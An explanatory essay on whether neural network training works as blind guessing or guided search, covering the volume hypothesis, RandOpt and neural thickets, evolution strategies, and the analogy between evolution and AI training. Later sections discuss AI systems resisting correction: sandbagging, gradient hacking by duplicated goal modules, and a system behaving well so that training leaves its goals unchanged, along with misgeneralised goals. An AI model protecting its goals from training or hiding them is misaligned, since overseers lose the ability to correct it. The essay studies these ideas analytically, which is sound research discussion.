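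Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because in a ReLU network of this kind, shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

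Much of SGD's advantage came from continuing to train after it had fitted the data. Guess and check stops at the first network that gets every training image right, even if it barely does so. SGD keeps increasing the margin, which is how far an image would have to change before the network changed its answer. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, almost all of them improved. Lower loss doesn't explain the whole gap, because after a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had losses similar to those of the guessed networks and were still more accurate when the losses matched.

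Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but barely changed those of random guessing, and the share of random networks that fitted the training images stayed the same. Adding layers made guessing worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level. In these experiments, therefore, the benefit of width came from the gradient, and the harm from depth came mostly from the architecture. Peleg and Hein expected depth to help both methods given enough data, but guessing was too slow for them to test this.

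### Why width can ruin guessing

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that width can make guess and check much worse. They studied matrix factorisation, in which each layer of the network is a grid of numbers and the network's output is the product of the grids. The task is to recover a whole grid from partial information about it. Here is a small case with one number missing:

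6  3  
2  ?

If the rows are multiples of each other, the missing number is 1. Mathematicians call such a grid rank one, the simplest kind of pattern a grid can have.

Suppose the network has two layers of weights with a single hidden neuron between them. It can produce only rank-one grids, so any guess that fits the three known numbers also gives the right fourth one. If the network instead has thousands of hidden neurons, each number in the output grid is a sum of thousands of small random contributions, and the four sums are practically independent. Nearly every guess then fails the check, and those that pass are no more likely than the rest to get the fourth number right. In the theorem, guess and check likewise falls to the level of chance as the width grows.

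Gradient descent avoids this problem if it starts from very small weights. It strengthens the dominant pattern in the known numbers much faster than any other, so in this example it ends close to 1 even in a very wide network.

Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random grids together, one pattern dominates the product. With two-by-two grids of numbers drawn from a bell curve, each extra layer typically halves the strength of the second pattern relative to the first, so the second is about a thousandth as strong after 10 layers and about a millionth after 20. Almost every guess is then close to rank one, so the guesses that fit the known numbers nearly always put something close to 1 in the gap. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves with depth, and saw both effects in experiments with five-by-five grids.

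Depth helps only when the true grid is simple, just as gradient descent on the three switches relied on a simple rule. This benefit also conflicts with Peleg and Hein's results on image networks, where extra layers made guessing worse. The theorems are therefore limited evidence about ordinary networks, which are usually both wide and deep. But they do rule out the volume hypothesis as a general law, because they identify a family of networks in which guessing fails and gradient descent can succeed.

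### Measuring the space around a solution

Guess and check is hopeless for larger networks, but researchers can start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding space of possible weights behaves similarly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) used this method to compare normal networks with "poisoned" ones, which are trained on the normal data plus extra examples with wrong labels. A poisoned network fits the normal data but does badly on new examples. The region around it was much smaller, which could explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks.

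Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved the method, which works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of weights, and move the trained network along it until its predictions differ from the original ones by a set amount.
2. Record the distance, and repeat for many directions.
3. Combine the distances into a volume, giving more weight to settings that a random initialisation is more likely to produce. The result is an estimate of the chance of drawing a network that behaves like this one.

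The volume is hard to estimate because there are so many dimensions. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10^14,700 times the volume. A few unusually long directions can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose used information already collected during training to sample more often from directions where the landscape is flatter, then corrected for the uneven sampling. This raised their estimates a great deal, though they are probably still too low.

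For a version of Pythia with 31 million weights, the estimated chance of randomly drawing a near copy was one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. An enormous number of different models could predict text equally well, so this isn't an estimate of the chance of drawing any good language model.

They also compared a normal and a poisoned network, each with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the poisoning held back its learning. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below the normal network's. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the comparison covers the regions around particular networks, not the total volumes of all good and all bad ones. In the three-switch example, the right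 rule took up more space than either wrong rule, but guessing still failed most of the time.

Scherlis and Belrose themselves doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training produces each network exactly in proportion to its share of the space. They favour a looser version that compares whole basins, the regions from which training flows to the same low-loss area.

### Good solutions in small regions

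Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also found that poisoned networks had smaller volumes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training data usually made the volume noticeably smaller. They then made the comparison with networks trained on extra correctly labelled examples instead.

Fan and colleagues trained one network on just 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000. The first got 67.5% of new images right, and the second got 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but when volume was measured using only those images, the more accurate network had by far the smaller region. Such regions are called sharp because a small change in the weights quickly raises the loss.

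With 60 images, excellent solutions exist but are so rare that neither SGD nor guessing is likely to find them. The volume hypothesis can explain why training on little data gives mediocre networks, but only if we drop the idea that the largest region always generalises best.

Adding data changes which regions are large. On MNIST, each tenfold increase in the number of images shortened the longest distance a trained network could move by about a third. Regions belonging to networks trained on less data shrank faster and soon disappeared, because those networks got the new images wrong. This left a previously small region as the largest. With the three switches, the fourth example likewise removed the last wrong rule and left the right one, whose volume had not grown.

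The pattern did not always hold. When networks learned modular addition or sorted points on a spiral, SGD-like training on larger datasets sometimes ended in a smaller region than that of a network trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest there may be many such small regions, which together fill a large part of the space. That would reconcile these results with the volume hypothesis, but their method measures one region at a time and can't count them.

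The same limitation matters for grokking. Fan and colleagues saw the region around their network shrink steadily as it moved from memorised answers to a general solution. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, instead estimated the total space and found that general solutions took up more of it than memorising ones. In their account, gradient training lowers the loss so quickly that it traps the network among the memorising solutions. A method that explored the space more widely removed the delay in reaching a general solution. Both findings can be true if each general solution occupies a small region but there are many of them. In that case, a fair random draw could beat a gradient-trained network that has not yet grokked.

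### Does the gap close with more data?

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to a range of tasks. They used methods that physicists use to count the possible states of a group of particles, treating the network's weights as the particles. Among networks with a low training loss, the most common kind generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough, which fits the theorem about width.

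Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used far larger datasets. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

To make counting possible, they used binary networks, whose weights are all either +1 or −1. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so the number of possible networks has almost 23,000 digits. They estimated how many of these had each combination of training and test accuracy by taking a random walk through the space. Each step flips a few weights and updates an estimate of how common each combination is. The walk favours moves to combinations that seem rare, so that it eventually visits them all about equally often. How common each combination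 is can then be calculated from how much favouring this required. For one of the larger networks, the process took 645 hours.

The table gives their results for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training images perfectly. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
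|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap in accuracy narrowed as the data grew, as it did in most of the other comparisons, including those with SGD. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles the earlier experiments. With few images, the networks that fit vary widely, and the gradient leads to unusually good ones. With more images, most of the networks that fit have similar accuracy, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

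Part of the gap in accuracy had to close because both methods were approaching 100%. The case looks weaker when judged by the ratio of errors. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by gradient descent when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On the clothing images, its advantage shrank by both measures. With a deeper network on MNIST, even the gap in percentage points widened again between 300 and 600 images.

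Gradient descent might also have a larger or smaller advantage in ordinary networks, because the networks in this experiment had binary weights. Such weights can't change in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues trained a continuous version of each weight and used only its sign in the network. The results with 600 images also don't show what would happen with 60,000, let alone with the training text of a language model.

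### If guessing did end in the same place

If the volume hypothesis held for large networks, the architecture and the data would explain why they generalise. The architecture would make some rules far more common than others among random weights, and the data would eliminate most of the wrong ones. The gradient would explain only why a feasible amount of computation is enough to find a network that fits. Engineers who wanted better generalisation would do better to work on the architecture or collect more data than to change the training method, unless a new method reached a lower loss.

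Even if guessed networks were as good as trained ones, the gradient would still be needed to explain much of how training finds a good network, because no amount of computing power would make guessing work for 10,000 images. Training would still be a guided search, even if the guidance didn't affect the quality of the result.

The experiments so far support a weaker claim, that much of generalisation doesn't depend on the gradient, because random networks that fit the data do much better than chance. In the MNIST test with 600 images, picking labels at random would have scored 10%. The architecture and the data together raised this to 75%, and gradient descent added 13.5 points. But when researchers guessed networks directly and gave SGD suitable initial weights, SGD found better networks than guessing did. The evidence that guessing would match SGD comes from estimates of volume, or from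 an approximation that leaves out feature learning.

How much the gradient contributes also seems to vary with the network's width, its depth and the amount of data, and today's large models are far outside the tested range on all three. This also makes it uncertain whether an AI system's goals can be predicted by counting the networks that would fit its training, since such a count is informative only if training picks among those networks roughly in proportion to their volume.

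## Why does random guessing work on a network that is already trained?

Researchers testing the volume hypothesis guessed every weight from scratch, but guessing is far more effective when it starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of MIT took pretrained language models and made small random changes to all their weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many of the altered models did better than the original at mathematics, programming or other tasks. Gan and Isola picked the best of several thousand altered models and combined their answers by vote, which often matched or beat standard methods that improve a model step by step.

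### How common are helpful changes?

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a small random change to the weights raises the model's score on a task by at least a given margin:

density(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the list of trained weights, s is the score, m is the margin and ε is the random change. The change to each weight is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001.

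They measured density in the Qwen2.5 family of language models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. With a margin of zero, density rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Density also rose with model size for larger margins, such as five points of accuracy.

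Gan and Isola ranked 500 random changes on each of seven tasks. The altered models were specialists, since changes that ranked near the top on one task often ranked low on others. The rankings for different tasks were less similar in larger models.

A toy case with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss on task A is (w − 1)² and the loss on task B is (w + 1)². Pretraining on both tasks leads to a compromise at w = 0, where the average loss is lowest. At that point the slope is −2 for task A and +2 for task B, so a small increase in w lowers the loss on A and raises it on B, and a small decrease does the opposite. For each task, half of all small changes to the pretrained weight are therefore improvements.

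A density of around a half is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because about half of all sufficiently small changes will raise a task's score wherever that score has a slope. The more informative findings are that larger models tolerate changes of this size, which nearly always made the smallest model perform worse on GSM8K, and that some of the improvements are large.

### Random changes to a curve predictor

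Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They gave it the start of a straight line, tried 1,000 random changes to the weights, and looked for any that continued the line correctly. The outcome depended on what the network had already learned:

| Pretraining | Result of random changes |
|---|---|
| None | Predictions barely change, and none follow the line |
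| Waves, lines, steps and other curves | Predictions vary widely, and some follow the line well |
| Straight lines only | The original is already almost perfect, so there is nothing to gain |

Gan and Isola call the first case a needle in a haystack, the second a thicket and the third a plateau. Larger changes to the untrained network produced more varied predictions, but still no good ones. In the thicket, the random changes produced the kinds of curves the network had seen in pretraining. They leave open whether varied training data also explains the thickets around large language models.

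### Five thousand guesses and a vote

To exploit these thickets, Gan and Isola used a method they call RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Test every copy on the same 200 training examples, which takes a million answers.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50, and return the most common answer.

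The changes made to each copy don't depend on any other copy's score, so the method is blind trial followed by a vote. All the copies can also run at once. Testing 2,000 copies of a model with seven billion weights took 3.2 minutes on 200 graphics processors.

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation to make rewarded answers more likely. They also included an evolution strategy, which uses the scores of random changes to estimate a gradient. All the methods used the same amount of computation for training. These are the accuracies for the Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights:

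| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt (50 votes) | Evolution strategy (50 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Short Python programs | 69.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| Putting a story in order | 54.7% | 49.0% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
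| Classifying chemical reactions | 38.5% | 44.7% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% |

RandOpt did well on mathematics, but all three step-by-step methods beat it on chemistry. The comparison favours RandOpt because it answers each question 50 times, while the methods in the middle columns answer once. When the evolution strategy also had 50 votes, it slightly outperformed RandOpt on both mathematics tasks.

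Generating those 50 answers means RandOpt needs about 50 times as much computation each time it is used. Gan and Isola reduced this computation through distillation, which trains the original model on answers from the best 50 copies but uses gradient descent to do so. The resulting single model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, with about 2% more training computation.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

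A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong for writing the answer in the wrong place. Gan and Isola measured how much this mattered for the same model on GSM8K. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model had the right number in the wrong format and RandOpt fixed the format. RandOpt corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3% and lost a right one on 0.7%. Fixing the format thus accounted for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. These shares imply that the original model scored about 56% under this strict check, well below the 79.8% in the table, so the same split may not apply to the table's smaller gain. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

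Another possibility is that training had taught the original models to perform below their real ability, which is called sandbagging, and that the noise disrupted this. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved a version of OLMo-3 whose training data and methods are public.

Voting also matters a great deal. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) report that the best single copy of the three-billion-weight model scored 10.4% on Countdown, barely above the original's 10.0%, while 50 copies voting together reached 58.4%. A vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters because right answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ. The best single copy sometimes improves more on the original. With OLMo-3-7B, it scored 74.4% on Countdown, up from 64.8%.

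Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and in these tests it picks the highest-scoring one. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step for every question. Each set of random numbers therefore acted like a slightly different model, with its own fixed preferences among tokens. They tested 1,000 sets, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers.

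They also tried an ordinary vote, in which the unaltered model answers 50 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. This involves no selection. The results for OLMo-3-7B were:

| Task | Original | Random weights (RandOpt) | Random token scores | Ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
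| Short Python programs | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

When Dufour and colleagues gave random weights and random token scores equal numbers of trials, 22 of 28 comparisons showed no significant difference, and each method won three of the other six. The ordinary vote did much better in their tests than in *Neural Thickets*, where it scored 66.8% on Countdown with the same model.

Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong, but it didn't always select for skill. On the chemistry task, RandOpt raised the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to 24.9%, while an ordinary vote never exceeded 6.9%. But the selected copies answered with the most common reaction type 76% of the time, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

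The two kinds of noise may work in much the same way. A small change to the weights alters the token scores by roughly the change multiplied by the slopes of the scores with respect to the weights. For OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases where noise in the weights made the model choose a different token.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful specialists near the trained weights, and they tested language models only up to seven billion weights. Zhang and colleagues found some structure there. In all 25 combinations of model and task they studied, separate halves of the best-scoring changes varied along more similar directions than chance would predict. The evidence against the thicket explanation therefore shows only that RandOpt can succeed without thickets, which may still exist.

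### Guidance still helps after pretraining

Even around a trained model, a search can need fewer trials if it learns from earlier guesses. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used a method that predicts the scores of untested changes from the results so far, then chooses the next change to test. To make this practical, they searched only 64 randomly chosen directions in the space of weights. In most settings, the best model from 200 guided trials matched or beat the best from 1,000 blind ones. On Countdown with the smallest model, the best guided result was 9.3% and the best blind result was 6.8%.

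Better search also made overfitting easier. On MATH-500, guided search found changes that raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the selection examples from 58.0% to 63.8%, but its score on new problems fell from 41.0% to 40.4%. With only 200 selection examples, some of the highest scores are due to luck.

Zhang and colleagues combined the guesses instead of choosing among them. They averaged the high-scoring changes, giving more weight to those that agreed with one another, and kept the result only if it also helped on held-out examples. With 500 random changes per round, this produced a single model that scored 8.1 points above the original on average. It recovered more than half of the gain from RandOpt's 50-way vote without the extra computation at use. *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026), a follow-up to RandOpt, repeated that method with distillation. After four rounds,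 a single OLMo-3-7B model scored 92.87% on GSM8K, while an evolution strategy with the same computation stayed just below 89%. Both methods use the results of one round to decide where to search next, so neither is purely blind.

Evolution strategies take this further by making hundreds of small updates. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used one to fine-tune (further train) all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights. Each step used only 30 random changes, compared with 10,000 in the 2017 MNIST experiment. On Countdown, the evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO with all seven models tested. For example, the Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights reached 60.5% with the evolution strategy and 32.5% in the better of two GRPO runs.

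As in the Sudoku experiment, 30 trials gave only a very rough estimate of the gradient. This may have been enough because a pretrained model's score on a task depends strongly on relatively few directions in weight space, an explanation *Neural Thickets* also discusses. Moving the weights in other directions would then be mostly harmless, at least for that task.

Training this way may harm performance on other tasks. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to train a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, which measures common sense. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times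 as far as GRPO had.

Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO slightly better on most tasks, contrary to Qiu and colleagues. The two groups disagree partly because they got different results from GRPO. With the one-billion-weight Llama model on Countdown, their results from evolution strategies were similar, at 15.2% and 16.8%. But Abdi and colleagues reached 37.6% with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues got no more than 14.5%.

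Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that forgetting isn't inevitable. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. The evolution strategy moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the average chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose slightly in all three models, whereas it fell with GRPO. But on single attempts, the largest model's average across the five tasks dropped by about half a point after the evolution strategy. Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier model forgot because it had overfitted a training set of only 200 examples. They also warn that evolution strategies may preserve some abilities better than others, especially over repeated rounds of training.

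### Where the abilities came from

RandOpt's selection step can add very little information. There are about 10^120 ways to choose 50 copies out of 5,000, so the choice provides at most about 50 bytes of information, far too little to specify how to do arithmetic or write Python. Almost everything the 50 copies can do must already have been in the original model, whose features came from gradient training on a huge amount of text.

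Gan and Isola's tests on weaker starting points are consistent with this. On Countdown, RandOpt failed to improve a GPT-2 model with 100 million weights and improved the smallest Qwen models only slightly. When it started from untrained weights, its accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. The gains also levelled off as the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require leaving the area around the pretrained weights, where blind guessing could again become hopeless.

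Blind trial can therefore adapt a model once guided search has built the features the model needs. The experiment with random token scores is the clearest example, because it changed none of the features that the network had learned through gradient training.

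## What does the answer change in arguments about AI?

People often base arguments about what AI systems understand, or what they will want, on assumptions about how training works. Some of these arguments fail if training is a guided search. Others depend on something else, such as what the finished network computes or how far the training data determine what it learns.

### Is it only association?

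According to one long-standing argument, neural networks succeed by brute force and mere association, so their success shows little understanding. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such networks reduce learning to statistical modelling. They thought a system sensitive only to frequencies would never acquire the systematic rules behind human thought, and they proposed instead a learner that forms theories and tests them against evidence.

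In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) accepts much of this description but not the conclusion. Associationism is the theory that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting links between experiences, as when Pavlov's dog came to expect food after a bell. Rothschild argues that most of deep learning rests on a similar process, in which a network produces an output, receives a measure of its error and changes slightly. Language models learn this way to predict tokens, and image generators learn to predict the noise engineers have added to a picture.

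Chess also fits this scheme, even though the only feedback is a win or a loss after dozens of moves. The program learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as the right answers, so a single result provides a target for every position.

In the simplest case, a single neuron with no ReLU, gradient descent on half the squared error makes exactly the same changes as the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in psychology. In that model, every signal that is present changes in strength in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the total prediction. Suppose food counts as 1, a bell starts with a strength of 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Over three meals, the bell's strength rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If a light now comes on together with the bell, the remaining error is 0.125, so the light gains 0.0625.

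That neuron learns by simple association, so it could never solve the light-bulb puzzle, where no single switch correlates with the bulb. A network with a hidden layer can, because backpropagation also adjusts the features between the input and the output. Rothschild points out that some elements of network design also have no counterpart in classical associationism. Image networks, for example, process every small patch of a picture in the same way.

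"Brute force" is a worse description of training than "association". Even on sparse parity, where training takes about as much computation as trying every set of switches, the network doesn't learn by trying them. On tasks like recognizing digits, training takes far less computation than any exhaustive search.

Rothschild's most useful distinction is between the learning process and its product. Training may be associative, but what it produces "is not itself associationist", and a language model working through a problem looks more like someone reasoning than like a conditioned animal. That resemblance could be misleading, so the stronger evidence comes from networks whose inner workings researchers have analysed. The network that learned modular addition first memorised its examples and later added numbers by combining angles. The same training method produced both strategies, so nobody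 could tell from the method alone which one the network was using.

Critics can still point to cases where a network learned something shallow. Some of the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to form questions learned a rule about word order instead of the grammar. Rothschild adds that deep networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them. But these findings are about particular networks and tasks. To judge whether a network understands something, we have to test it on unfamiliar problems or examine its weights. The fact that it learned by small corrections is very weak evidence either way.

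### Will AI goals drift as human goals did?

Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, yet people use contraception and eat ice cream. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training could similarly give an AI system goals that its developers did not choose or predict.

The case for the analogy between evolution and training is that both select for results. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when such food was scarce, so selection favoured it just as it would have favoured a desire for good nutrition, until the food supply changed. Similarly, if something correlated with reward goes together with the intended goal in training, a network that pursues it scores as well as one that pursues the goal. This argument needs only a process that rewards behaviour and an environment that later changes, so it doesn't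 depend on blind mutation.

Some critics dispute the comparison's premise that natural selection targeted genetic fitness and humans missed the target. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that humans are still partly aligned with natural selection, because people who want to pass on their traits to children in effect want to propagate their genes. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* denies that fitness was ever the target.

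A more damaging objection is that natural selection acts only on the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky has himself roughly estimated the difference. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he guesses that 7.5 megabytes of it describe how to wire the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even at one byte per connection it would hold some 13 million times as much information as those wiring instructions. Learning has to supply nearly all of the rest, and selection can influence it only indirectly.

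Barnett and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This comparison also has a weakness, because children have innate drives that AI developers haven't reproduced, and those drives affect what children learn from their upbringing.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to treating modern life as a test of what evolution trained. Engineers train a network on one set of inputs and then use the same network on others, whereas each person today has a new brain that learned in a modern environment. Modern people therefore differ from their ancestors partly because they had different training. On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, which is an ordinary result of learning.

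Pope also argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because evolution works on two levels, selection on genomes and learning within a lifetime. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one round of selection. For most of history, nearly everything individuals learned died with them. Culture then let people pass on some of it, so a huge amount of learning that would have been lost began to accumulate. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning for every one they keep, so he sees no reason to expect a jump from the same cause. He still thinks AI could advance very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

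### What plays the part of the genome?

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, asks which part of AI development really corresponds to evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a human.) He says the analogy has three ingredients. An outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself once the search has ended. Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of the three, and prefers a different comparison:

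| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that engineers write for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

Engineers are the only counterpart to evolution in AI development. Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a network that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles and take a lot of compute to run, so people have always designed them by hand.

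Large language models fit the three ingredients better than the systems Byrnes had in mind do. Gradient descent determines how they solve problems, and they keep solving them after their weights stop changing. They also pick up new information within a conversation, so some people compare training to evolution and this short-term learning to what an animal learns in its lifetime. That version of the analogy works better the more a model learns while in use.

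In his answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes traces the disagreement to different views of psychology. He thinks evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm and the rewards that drive it. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker give more weight to what evolution built in directly, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker's side. If much of the mind is innate, then selection shaped human motives fairly directly, and comparing selection to gradient descent makes more sense.

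Rejecting the analogy doesn't show that AI will be safe. Byrnes expects serious difficulty controlling a system's goals whether people design its learning algorithm or an automated search finds it.

### Is selection a gradient step?

People on AI forums also disagree about whether "mutate and select" is mathematically the same as SGD. One participant proved that, in a simplified model, selection moves a genome along the slope of fitness on average, much as Whitelam and colleagues showed for networks. In the model's basic version, one parent has two offspring and one of them survives. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, organisms don't exchange genes, and the measure of fitness never changes.

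A critic replied that the model's step size and random noise don't match those of SGD, and that a large population would spread across the landscape and split into separate groups, each following its own path. The proof's author admitted that it didn't show the noise was of the same kind, but considered the step size a detail because engineers use many variants of SGD with different step sizes. A second version of the model allows for larger populations if genes mix freely, which prevents separate species from forming.

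The proof shows that selection follows the slope of fitness with respect to genes. This supports a real similarity, but it can't settle the argument about goals. That argument depends on how closely genes determine what an animal wants, which no result about the search can establish.

Gradient descent and selection on random mutations can also behave very differently when mutations are not tiny. Suppose a network stores its goal in two identical modules and works properly only when they agree. Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system might protect its goals from training in a similar way, which they call gradient hacking. The duplication protects the goal well against mutation, because a random change will almost always alter the two modules differently. The network then performs badly, and selection discards the change. Gradient descent can overcome this protection by changing both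 modules together.

To see this in numbers, let each module be a single number, a or b, with the loss

L = (2 − (a + b)/2)² + 100(a − b)²

The first part of the loss is lowest when the average of the two numbers is 2, and the second part penalises any difference between them. Both numbers start at 1, so the loss starts at 1. Because they are equal, the slope of the penalty is zero, and the slope of the whole loss with respect to each number is −1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step of gradient descent raises both to 1.001, and after 5,000 steps both are within 0.01 of 2.

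If a mutation raises only a, from 1 to 1.1, the loss almost doubles, to 1.9. If both numbers mutate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% of mutations lower the loss. In a module with thousands of weights that all have to match, the chance of a mutation lowering the loss would be negligible. In the two-number case, though, nearly half of mutations lower the loss when they are far smaller than 0.01, and selection again follows the slope on average.

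A cleverer way of combining the modules wouldn't protect them from training, as long as the output changes smoothly. If the output equals the shared value whenever the modules agree, then raising both together has to change the output. The output's slopes with respect to the two modules therefore can't both be zero, so gradient descent can change them. This rules out one kind of protection against training, but a system might have others, such as behaving well so that training doesn't push its goals to change.

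### What the evolution argument leaves standing

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent to breeding, in which people choose the traits they want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a similar suggestion. He thinks that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably produce friendly people across the present range of human ability, but might plausibly fail at some level far beyond it. The breeding analogy therefore supports a much more tentative warning about AI than the analogy with natural selection does.

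Direct evidence is better than any of these analogies. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they put the coin in random places in just a few percent of the training games, the problem went away.

Gradient descent can produce a goal that the trainers didn't intend, even though it adjusts every weight directly. The training games gave the same reward for two different goals, so the gradient couldn't distinguish between them. This part of the evolution argument holds whether or not training is blind. But the experiment also shows that a small change to the data can be enough to correct the goal, if someone notices that the data fit more than one. It is harder to correct a system with an unintended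 goal that behaves well in every situation its trainers can create, and we can't infer from evolution how likely such a system is.

### Counting the possible goals

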